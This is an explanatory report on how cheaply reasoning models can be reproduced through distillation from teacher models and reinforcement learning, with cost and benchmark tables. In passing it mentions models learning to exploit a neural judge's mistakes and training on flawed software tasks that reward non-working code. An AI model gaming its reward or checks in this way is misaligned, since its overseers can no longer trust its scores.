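With a closed teacher, the developer can have it score each of the student's attempts in words, but this takes many queries. The alternative is to train a critic, a separate model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and whose scores serve as the reward. Cui and colleagues found that a critic can do this well and still give all of the student's attempts nearly the same score, which leaves little basis for ranking them. In one training run, this happened in about 15% of the groups of attempts. Their correction reduced that to below 2%.

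*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation improves a model quickly and then stalls, while reinforcement learning improves it slowly. The paper's method builds the teacher's preferences into the reinforcement learning objective. It raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 44.5 to 56.0, compared with 53.1 for on-policy distillation and 52.8 for reinforcement learning. These final scores are close, so the teacher's main benefit on this test was faster training.

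### The compute for a 32-billion-parameter student

Epoch AI puts the text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. That is about 5,000 tokens for each of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through them costs

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This takes about 650 chip hours at the speed DeepSeek's chips reached when training V3, or about $1,300 at the rental price the company assumed. Each additional pass costs the same.

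Writing the traces takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. R1 has 37 billion active parameters:

2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

If the filter throws away half of what the teacher writes, this doubles. The sum also leaves out attention and the chips' idle time.

The student started from a base model, however. DeepSeek used Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, which put its pre-training data at 18 trillion tokens:

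6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 4,500 times the compute needed for one pass through the traces. The last line of the table adds Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 itself.

| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the traces | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
| The above and generating the traces | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| The above and pre-training the student's base | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
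| The above and training the teacher | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |

The student took about as much compute as R1 when the training of the student's base model is included. All of the saving came from post-training, where R1 needed up to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the student needed about 1/160 of that.

The right line to use depends on the question. A group that downloads both the base model and the traces needs only the compute in the first line. Repeating the work without Qwen2.5 or R1 would take roughly the compute in the last. Attributing all of the teacher's compute to one student overstates that student's share, since R1 has its own users and DeepSeek trained six students on the same examples. Laws that count training compute also have to specify which of this compute to count.

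Published figures for distillation often include only the cost of fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V3 to illustrate how cheap distillation is, describing it as a smaller student of R1 that was fine-tuned for about 10,000 dollars and whose pre-training costs were not reported. But V3 is the same size as R1 and is the base model R1 was built on, and DeepSeek did publish its pre-training cost. The 10,000 dollars matches what DeepSeek reported spending to create R1's fine-tuning data, so the example may come from a misread table.

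Smaller students save compute even counting the compute used to pre-train their base models. Pre-training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of R1's total, but the smaller model is weaker.

### What R1's students can do

DeepSeek fine-tuned its students on the 800,000 examples without any reinforcement learning. Epoch AI collects the scores of those built on Qwen2.5, in per cent:

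| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH, but about a third on the harder AIME problems. On GPQA Diamond, it scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers per question. The two smallest students also had a head start in mathematics. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built them on Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already specialised in the subject.

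Independent measurements agree with DeepSeek's. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested the student models and their base models under the same conditions. On AIME 2024, distillation raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 11.3% to 28.7% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 20.7% to 52.3%. The error margins are about four to six percentage points because the competition has only 30 problems. Both students scored lower on AIME 2025 (22.3% and 39.0%), but so did their base models, so the newer problems may be harder. The Hindustan Times reports a similar gain from a study in the July 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in which a small DeepSeek model trained on the 800,000 examples rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test.

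DeepSeek tested whether a student could learn as much without a teacher by giving the 32-billion-parameter base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, against 72.6 for the distilled student, and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, against 57.2. The gap was much smaller on MATH, at 91.6 against 94.3. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a second comparison, by the French company Mistral, in which a distilled 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7 and its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning averaged 58.9. That gap of less than two points hardly supports the paper's conclusion that small models need distillation to perform strongly. How much a teacher adds seems to depend a good deal on the teacher and on how well the developer runs the reinforcement learning.

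In a smaller experiment, fine-tuning a model on the answers of a version trained by reinforcement learning gave it almost the entire gain in accuracy without any reinforcement learning of its own. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model by reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 62.6% to 74.8%. They then fine-tuned the original model on up to eight correct answers per training question. It reached 63.4% when the answers were its own and 74.2% when they came from the version trained by reinforcement learning.

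### How few examples are enough

In early 2025 several groups competed to train reasoning models this way with as little money or data as possible. Sky-T1, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of an open reasoning model, and its makers put the training cost at under $450. The s1 project trained a model of the same size on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. That model beat o1-preview, the first public version of o1, by up to 27% on competition mathematics, according to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025). Other groups built much larger collections, of 1.4 million and 3.2 million traces, and a model trained on the larger one won a prize competition in olympiad mathematics.

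The results of s1 came with a hidden advantage. Its student was an "instruct" model, one that Alibaba had already post-trained, typically with some reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues removed that advantage by starting from the plain Qwen2.5 base with 32 billion parameters. Their 920 prompts were all the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They compared the student with three published models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone:

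| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 16.8 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 34.9 |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 60.0 |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 48.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 20.9 | 57.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 48.4 |

Practice on old AIME problems must help with new ones, but the student also improved on HMMT, another school competition, and on GPQA's science questions. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student reached 72.6 on AIME 2024 with almost 900 times as many examples. The first student therefore got roughly four-fifths as much improvement from 920 traces, though the two groups may have run the test somewhat differently. If R1's traces were about as long as the first student's answers (14,000 tokens), five passes through them took roughly 1.2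 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/250,000 of the compute used to train the base model.

This seems to require a large base model. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 instruct models of several sizes on the 1,000 examples from s1 and compared them with DeepSeek's students. At 32 billion parameters, the s1 version scored about the same as DeepSeek's student on GPQA (60.1 and 59.6), somewhat lower on MATH (87.0 and 91.4), and far lower on AIME (36.7 and 83.3). At 1.5 billion, it scored 42.6 on MATH, about half the score of DeepSeek's student. The AIME figures are rough, because DeepSeek's 7-billion student scored below its 1.5-billion one in the same test. The general pattern is still plausible, since a capable model can learn from a thousand traces how to use what it already has, while a small model needs to learn much more from them.

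### Style and ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) is an influential warning about distillation that predates reasoning models. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the results about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests of specific abilities showed that the training had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. The researchers advised developers to work on better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones.

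Unlike those answers, reasoning traces include the working, so a student can learn from them when to check a step or give up on an approach. The gains above are also gains in correct answers to hard problems, which a fluent style cannot produce. Still, the students do copy style. Hu and colleagues counted words and found that their student used "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" about as often as R1 does, while the models trained by reinforcement learning hardly used them. When they blocked the student from producing these words, its scores fell but stayed comparable, and it found other ways to express doubt or change course. In a later version, *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), they credit the gain to habits such as trying several approaches and monitoring one's own progress.

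Habits may not be enough for new abilities. Kim and colleagues separate accuracy, the chance of a right answer on one attempt, from capability, which is whether a right answer turns up at all in many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy is low, but it is able to solve the problem. The researchers compared a small base model with two students. One was DeepSeek's, trained on the 800,000 examples. The other was trained only on teacher answers to questions that the base model could already solve in some of its attempts. Both students became much more accurate, but only DeepSeek's became clearly more capable, and the second student even did worse on the hardest questions.

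Kim and colleagues infer that a student gains new abilities only from new knowledge in the traces. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's student also had a much larger and more varied training set, so the experiment does not show whether new knowledge or the quantity of data made the difference. Either way, the result refines the 2023 warning. Training on a few traces makes a model reliable at tasks it could barely do before. To go beyond that, the student needs broad coverage, which requires far more than a thousand examples.

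### Traces, summaries and bare answers

Several companies now hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary, partly to make the models harder to copy. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much each kind of output helps train a student model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the outputs of three commercial models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark.

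| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

Training on summaries helped the student less than training on full traces but still gave a real gain, and bare answers generally helped least. The contrast is large on GSM8K, probably partly because a student trained on bare answers also learns to answer without any working, which would hurt on problems with several steps. On MATH, traces added only one to five points over bare answers. Allouah and colleagues see the same pattern in both tests, but the MATH result looks more like a small model that cannot yet follow the reasoning.

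A teacher also writes an explanation for the user after it finishes reasoning. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) compared shortened versions of a teacher's output as training text and found that this explanation gave the best balance of accuracy and length, ahead of generic summaries with the same number of tokens. Users can therefore still collect useful training text when the teacher's reasoning is hidden.

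### When the student is too small

Training on a stronger model's reasoning traces can make a very small student worse. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes an attempt to distil QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba, into instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The students wrote much longer and more sophisticated-looking reasoning but scored lower on MATH and AIME than before. This closely resembles the 2023 outcome, when students were trained on chat answers instead of reasoning traces.

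*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) proposed that a student model learns less from a teacher that is too far ahead of it than from a weaker one, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. Small models in the study did better with shorter, simpler reasoning, and better still with a mixture of simple and advanced examples. If this always held, a group training small models would gain little from access to the very best ones.

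Kajitsuka and colleagues re-ran part of the study with its public code and data, and also measured the students' scores before distillation, which the original study had not done. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse at mathematics, whichever teacher they had, so the original comparison had mostly measured which teacher did less harm. The original study had also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which excluded the stronger teacher's correct answers to problems the weaker teacher had failed.

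For a fairer test, they chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points, and trained students on all of each teacher's correct traces. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation helped consistently on 11 tasks, and 8 of those showed signs of a capacity gap. With teachers that wrote short or long reasoning, only 2 of 10 tasks showed such signs. Where one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of that advantage came from having more correct traces, not from better reasoning in the traces.

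These are mostly single runs on small test sets. Even so, an effect that appears in eight of eleven tasks deserves more weight than the paper gives it. The capacity gap seems real for the smallest students, but it does not justify choosing a weak teacher when a far better one is available.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI tried to express the benefit as a saving in pre-training compute by comparing models trained on R1's outputs with ordinary models that reach the same scores. The models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. These results differ so much that neither is a reliable general figure.

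There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens is one example, though better data also contributed to it. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from its larger ones, and their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Using fewer parameters is a different saving from using fewer tokens, and neither converts neatly into FLOP.

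Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can reduce a developer's compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by far more if the developer cares about only one or two. It doubts that the broad reduction reaches tenfold, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of skills. The R1 students' results are consistent with this. They do best on moderately difficult mathematics problems, and their losses are larger on harder problems and on science questions.

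Developers also usually need to do more training after distillation. Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, for the view that a model that reasons well across many kinds of task usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A developer with a good teacher model can start that training with a much better model, but still has to build the tasks and pay for the training.

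## Reinforcement learning on a model someone else pre-trained

A developer can also train an open-weight model to reason without a teacher model. The developer needs problems whose answers a program can check, and a model that already solves some of them occasionally. DeepSeek used this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to make R1-Zero.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek used simple, fixed rules to reward R1-Zero for correct answers and for following the required format. It didn't use a neural network to judge the answers, because in long training a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long worked solutions, then added a reward for keeping to one language. Small groups could use the same method with a much smaller base model.

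### One training step

At each step, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts each reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely. Correct answers count for more when they are rarer, so a single correct answer among eight would have an advantage of +2.65.

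The older method, PPO, trains an additional network (a critic) to estimate how well the model should do, which takes memory. GRPO uses the group's average instead. Both methods limit how far one step can move the model. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the token contributes

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2, a token from a correct answer that had a probability of 0.10 contributes nothing more once it passes 0.12.

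If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, even though generating the answers used compute. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 92% of groups. The method therefore depends heavily on what the base model can already do.

Developers save compute by choosing problems of the right difficulty. Xu and colleagues, who trained VibeThinker-1.5B at Sina Weibo, multiply each advantage by a weight:

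w = exp(−λ × D)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's success rate on the problem and 50%. With λ = 1, the weight is 1 for a problem the model solves half the time, 0.88 for one it solves in two of eight attempts, and 0.73 for one it solves in one of eight.

### Cheap runs from TinyZero to VibeThinker

TinyZero, which Jiayi Pan and other researchers at Berkeley released in January 2025, used R1-Zero's method to train small Qwen2.5 base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers put the cost at under 30 dollars and reported that a 3-billion-parameter model learned to check and revise its attempts. They reproduced the method on a toy problem but did not reproduce R1-Zero's scores.

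DeepScaleR, also from Berkeley, used reinforcement learning on competition mathematics to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, this raised the model's score from 28.5 to 43.1 on AIME 2024 and from 22.7 to 31.5 on AIME 2025, where its final score was still less than half of R1's 70.0.

VibeThinker-1.5B beat R1 on that test in November 2025. It took about as many chip hours to train as DeepScaleR, though on a faster chip. The table's training figures cover post-training only. The scores for the other models come from their developers' reports or other published work.

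| Model | Starting model | Chip hours | Cost in dollars | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3 base | 147,000 (H800) | 294,000 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| DeepScaleR | R1's 1.5B student | 3,800 (A100) | 4,500 | 31.5 | 20.5 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3,900 (H800) | 7,800 | 74.4 | 46.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | not published | not published | 91.4 | 70.2 |

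VibeThinker-1.5B trails R1 by 25 points on GPQA Diamond's science questions. It also trails in programming, scoring 55.9 to R1's 65.9 on one version of LiveCodeBench. DeepScaleR scored 20.5 on GPQA, below the 25 expected from guessing, so the test program probably failed to read some of its answers.

Sina Weibo used mostly public data sets, plus some synthetic data of its own, for the distillation stage before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues don't name the teacher model. Several large public collections of reasoning traces came out in 2025 after R1's release, so R1's outputs may well have helped train the model that beat it. The base model scored 4.3 on AIME 2025 and the final model scored 74.4. Without a score between the two stages, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from distillation and how much from reinforcement learning.

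At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached when training V3, 3,900 GPU-hours would come to 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pre-training a model of this size on Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so Sina Weibo added at most about 3% to the compute Alibaba had already used.

In *VibeThinker-3B*, the same team (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the strongest small reasoning model of 2026. It has twice as many parameters as VibeThinker-1.5B and a longer training sequence. The team again began with distillation, using several unnamed "strong teacher models". In a second round of fine-tuning, they kept only long traces for problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts. They then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, programming and science in turn. At the start of each phase, they dropped problems that the model always or never solved. Finally,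 they fine-tuned one model on the best answers from all three phases and trained it to follow instructions.

VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3 on AIME 2026, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2 (94.2), which has over 200 times as many parameters. On GPQA Diamond, it scored slightly below the original R1 and 12 points below V3.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that a few billion parameters can be enough for reasoning, while factual knowledge needs many more. Their results fit this idea, but they trained only small models and did not vary size and knowledge separately.

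Sina Weibo may have trained VibeThinker-3B cheaply, but nobody outside the company can check. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* notes that the model's report gives neither chip hours nor a full cost, and does not test how much each training stage contributes. The model probably cost more to train than its predecessor, which cost $7,800, because each token takes twice as much arithmetic and the training has more stages.

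The lowest costs have kept falling. *PocketRL* (Du, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for $4.71, in under eight hours on one RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Du calls the trained model competitive and puts the cost at less than 9% of that of training comparable models. The saving comes from cutting memory use by 84%. The program compresses the optimiser's records and stores each parameter in 16 bits, plus 4 bits for the rounding error so that small updates aren't lost.

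### More reliable, or newly capable?

As with distillation, these gains may reflect new abilities or only greater reliability at problems the model could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two Qwen3 base models with versions trained by GRPO on mathematics problems, without distillation. The table gives the percentage of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 that each model solved.

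| Attempts per problem | 4B base | 4B after training | 8B base | 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

Training nearly doubled the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model did just as well. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 and concluded that current reinforcement learning mainly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

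The trained model can even score lower than the base model at high k. Suppose training raises the chance of solving an easier problem from 20% to 60%, but lowers the chance of solving a hard one from 1% to 0.1%. Average accuracy rises sharply, but with 256 attempts, both versions are almost certain to solve the easier problem, and the chance of solving the hard one falls from 92% to 23%. Training also makes the answers less varied. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the 4-billion-parameter base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, and its trained version wrote 3.2.

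These numbers probably overstate the base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Some of the base model's successes that came only after many attempts may be lucky guesses, and the test program does not check the working.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated text with the 4-billion-parameter base model, but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy from training. Starting the base model's responses with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone recovered 35%.

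The rest of the experiment suggests that training changes more than the model's style. The base model's score fell from 10.0% to 4.5% when a fixed rule made it write "Wait" at certain points. Power sampling, which favours the answers that are already most likely under the base model, brought no consistent gain on AIME. So the trained model must have learned where to change course and what to write there.

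The combined model also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. That difference is probably real, but the combined model's lead over the base model may be chance. The result suggests that comparing only the two models' own pass@k scores misses some useful learning, though Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created solutions the base model could never have produced.

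### Random rewards and leaked problems

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by about 21 points even when answers were rewarded at random, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, and Zhang and colleagues cite the paper among the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what the base model can already do.

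Random rewards should push each token up about as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain partly to GRPO's clipping, which slightly favours tokens that were already likely. In this Qwen model, that bias strengthened a useful tendency to write small programs while working through problems. Random rewards did little for models from other families, such as Llama, which lacked that tendency. A group that tests a new training method only on Qwen may therefore credit the method with a gain that almost any training would have produced.

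Leaked test problems are another possible explanation. If a model memorised the answers to a test during pre-training, even meaningless rewards might help it recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and the model completed the rest word for word in more than half of cases. It could not do this with problems published after its release. Xu and colleagues describe the opposing view, also from 2025, that leakage is not the main factor and that even noisy rewards can bring out an ability if the base model is already strong at the task.

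They side with the second view because Alibaba released VibeThinker-1.5B's base model in September 2024, before AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 took place, so those problems cannot have been in its pre-training data. The dates don't rule out test problems in the fine-tuning data, which Sina Weibo chose later. The team removed any training example that shared a run of ten words with a test problem, but this filter would miss a problem that someone had reworded.

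In a better test, Xu and colleagues ran VibeThinker-3B on eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, which they describe as unseen. It passed all the hidden tests on 123 of 128 attempts (96.1%). If the problems were new to the model, memorised answers are unlikely to explain that result.

However, the contests are not a good way to rank models, because there were only 32 problems, with four attempts at each, and the strongest models solved nearly all of them. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7% under the same rules, which allowed one Python program per attempt and no corrections. Sina Weibo did not train VibeThinker-3B to use tools or to work on its own in a large code base, as Raschka notes, so a high score here is weak evidence of how well it would do everyday software work.

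### Longer training and new combinations

Yue and colleagues' conclusion may hold only for fairly short training. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student for an unusually long time on a wider range of tasks. They report that it learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model might have solved them eventually with more attempts, but going from no successes to regular ones is more than a small gain in reliability. In competition mathematics, though, the ProRL model ended up only slightly ahead of DeepScaleR, which started from the same student. Xu and colleagues list AIME 2025 scores of 33.3 for the ProRL model, 31.5 for DeepScaleR and 22.7 for the student.

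The cleanest evidence for new abilities comes from an artificial task. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters, one at a time, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. Afterwards, the model could combine operations in ways it had not practised, including combinations of more than two. Most difficult mathematics also consists of familiar steps in unfamiliar combinations, so it would take a very strict definition of a new ability to say that the model learned nothing new because it already had every step.

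The evidence still suggests that small, short runs mainly make a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do. This is a large practical gain because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the one success. It also explains why a few thousand chip hours are enough, since the base model, and often a teacher model as well, already supplies most of the ability.

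### What larger runs need

Mathematics problems are easy to grade, but training a model as a programming agent requires environments, each of which combines a task, the software to work on and a program that checks whether the result is correct. Good environments are hard to build. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE*, an account of the data company's training system, reports that nearly a third of the software tasks in public training sets accept a wrong solution, so training on them rewards code that does not work.

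Snowflake's training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Better tasks raised the score to 65.0%. The company also tried two public training recipes on only 160 tasks. Both reached about 70% of the possible reward and then lost much of it. A recipe that looks good after a day may fail later, so chips alone are not enough for a long run.

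Companies that start from the largest open-weight models face the same demands on a larger scale. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes further training of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained extensively by reinforcement learning. Cognition tripled its number of environments and used early versions of its model to find and repair weak grading programs. On Cognition's own programming test, the model's score rose from 44.2% to 50.0%, close to the 50.9% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests command-line work, it rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, but Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

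Reflection AI's run for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, gives an idea of the largest budgets. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), the company ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. The model made over 100 million attempts in nearly a million environments. If all the chips ran throughout, that is about 7 million chip hours, 48 times as many as R1's entire post-training used, and on a much faster chip. Reflection says scores were still rising when the run ended, but Beam scored below several other open-weight models on programming tests.

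Reinforcement learning now seems to take up a large share of leading developers' compute. Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training used less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, but that compute for such training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, the two would be equal within about half a year, after which reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the total compute budget. Epoch AI's figures for individual models are rough. It estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, but the chip hours DeepSeek later published imply less than 4%.

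According to the Hindustan Times, American firms now devote more than half of their computing resources to such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The newspaper gives no source for either figure, and its category may include experiments and data generation as well as training released models.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published a similar figure for a model it built on another company's. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, through continued pre-training followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same model, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into its own additional training. If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as it took to make the base model. Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's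 independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

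## How much of the original model is matched

A model that only has to do well on one test can beat the leading models on it with almost no training compute. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published in October 2025, is an extreme case. It has 7 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as R1.

### A 7-million-parameter puzzle solver

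ARC-AGI is a series of tests that use puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three grids with their correct transformations, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, lists these scores in per cent:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 34.5 | 3.0 |
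| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 inside a custom program | 79.6 | 29.4 |

The network holds a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers six times, then revises the draft, and goes through this cycle 48 times before it answers. The competition's organisers gave the paper first place among the year's papers, according to their technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

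Training took about three days on four H100 chips, or 288 chip hours. That is a ten-thousandth of the chip hours DeepSeek used to train V3, and would cost about 720 dollars at 2.49 dollars an hour. The network trained on the public ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones, each in a thousand altered versions with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, flipped or shifted. It also learned a separate code for each version of each puzzle, so it seems to need training on a puzzle's worked examples before it can attempt that puzzle, whereas R1 can attempt a new one straight away.

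The Tiny Recursive Model can't read or write text, and it gives only one answer to each input. It also doesn't carry over from one kind of puzzle to another. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudokus and mazes, and the design that solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus solved none of the mazes. R1 solved none of the Sudokus or mazes, but outscoring it on these puzzles isn't the same as reproducing a language model, since an ordinary Sudoku program can solve all the Sudokus. Making the network larger didn't help, because with so little training data it began to memorise the examples.

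Grok 4 was already well ahead when the paper came out. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the organisers' own test, according to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post comparing open and closed models. The small network's 7.8% comes from the public puzzles, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large doesn't depend on the choice of puzzles.

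### Why a match on one test overstates the match in general

Developers and reporters usually choose which test to quote after seeing the results. Suppose a follower's model scores 10 points below the leader's on average, and the gap varies between tests with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the follower has a 10.6% chance of leading on any one test. Its chance of leading on at least one of 20 independent tests is

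1 − (1 − 0.106)²⁰ ≈ 0.89

Real tests overlap in what they measure, which lowers the figure, but a developer who runs many of them can still expect at least one flattering result.

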